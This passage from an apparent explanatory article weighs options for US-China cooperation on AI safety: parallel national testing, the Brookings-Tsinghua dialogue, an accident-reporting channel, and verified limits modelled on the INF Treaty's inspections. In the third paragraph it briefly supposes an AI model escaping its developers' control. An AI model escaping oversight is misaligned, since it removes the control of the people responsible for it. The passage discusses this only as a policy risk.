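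Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, favours working on safety in parallel. Each government would test and regulate its own companies' models for its own reasons, and the two would share some of what they learned. Neither has to trust the other much, since a country that stops its own chatbots from helping terrorists is safer even if its rival does nothing. The approach is weakest where safety means giving up a lead. Self-interest will lead a government to fund better tests, but not to stop a promising training run unless it fears the resulting model more than it fears its rival.

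Scholars at Brookings have argued for a limited official dialogue on the most urgent risks, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October discussion at Brookings about practical steps. Brookings and Tsinghua University had already run unofficial talks for several years, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because Yuyuan Tantian's first item for the November session was to agree on what counts as a major risk.

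The incident channel could also test each side's honesty without requiring either to give up much. A prompt warning from Beijing about an escaped model that nobody outside China had noticed would be much better evidence of honesty than a warning about one that American intelligence had already spotted. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two countries might want to begin with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build mutual trust. But a government that keeps its word on farm trade, or even on reporting accidents, could still cheat on a training limit that might make it lose the AI race.

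Supporters of a verified treaty, such as Scher and colleagues and Senator Bernie Sanders, think the danger is too great to wait for trust to develop. The INF Treaty gives them some support, because Washington and Moscow signed it while many American officials still distrusted Gorbachev. At the signing, Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". American inspectors later lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Much of the trust between the two governments developed after the inspections began.

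But inspectors at Votkinsk could measure whatever left the gate, and a missile is much harder to conceal than a copy of an AI model. Convincing most of Washington also took more than four years of increasingly large Soviet concessions. AI companies can train several generations of models in that time, so a limit that first required the same kind of proof might come too late to stop the systems its supporters fear.
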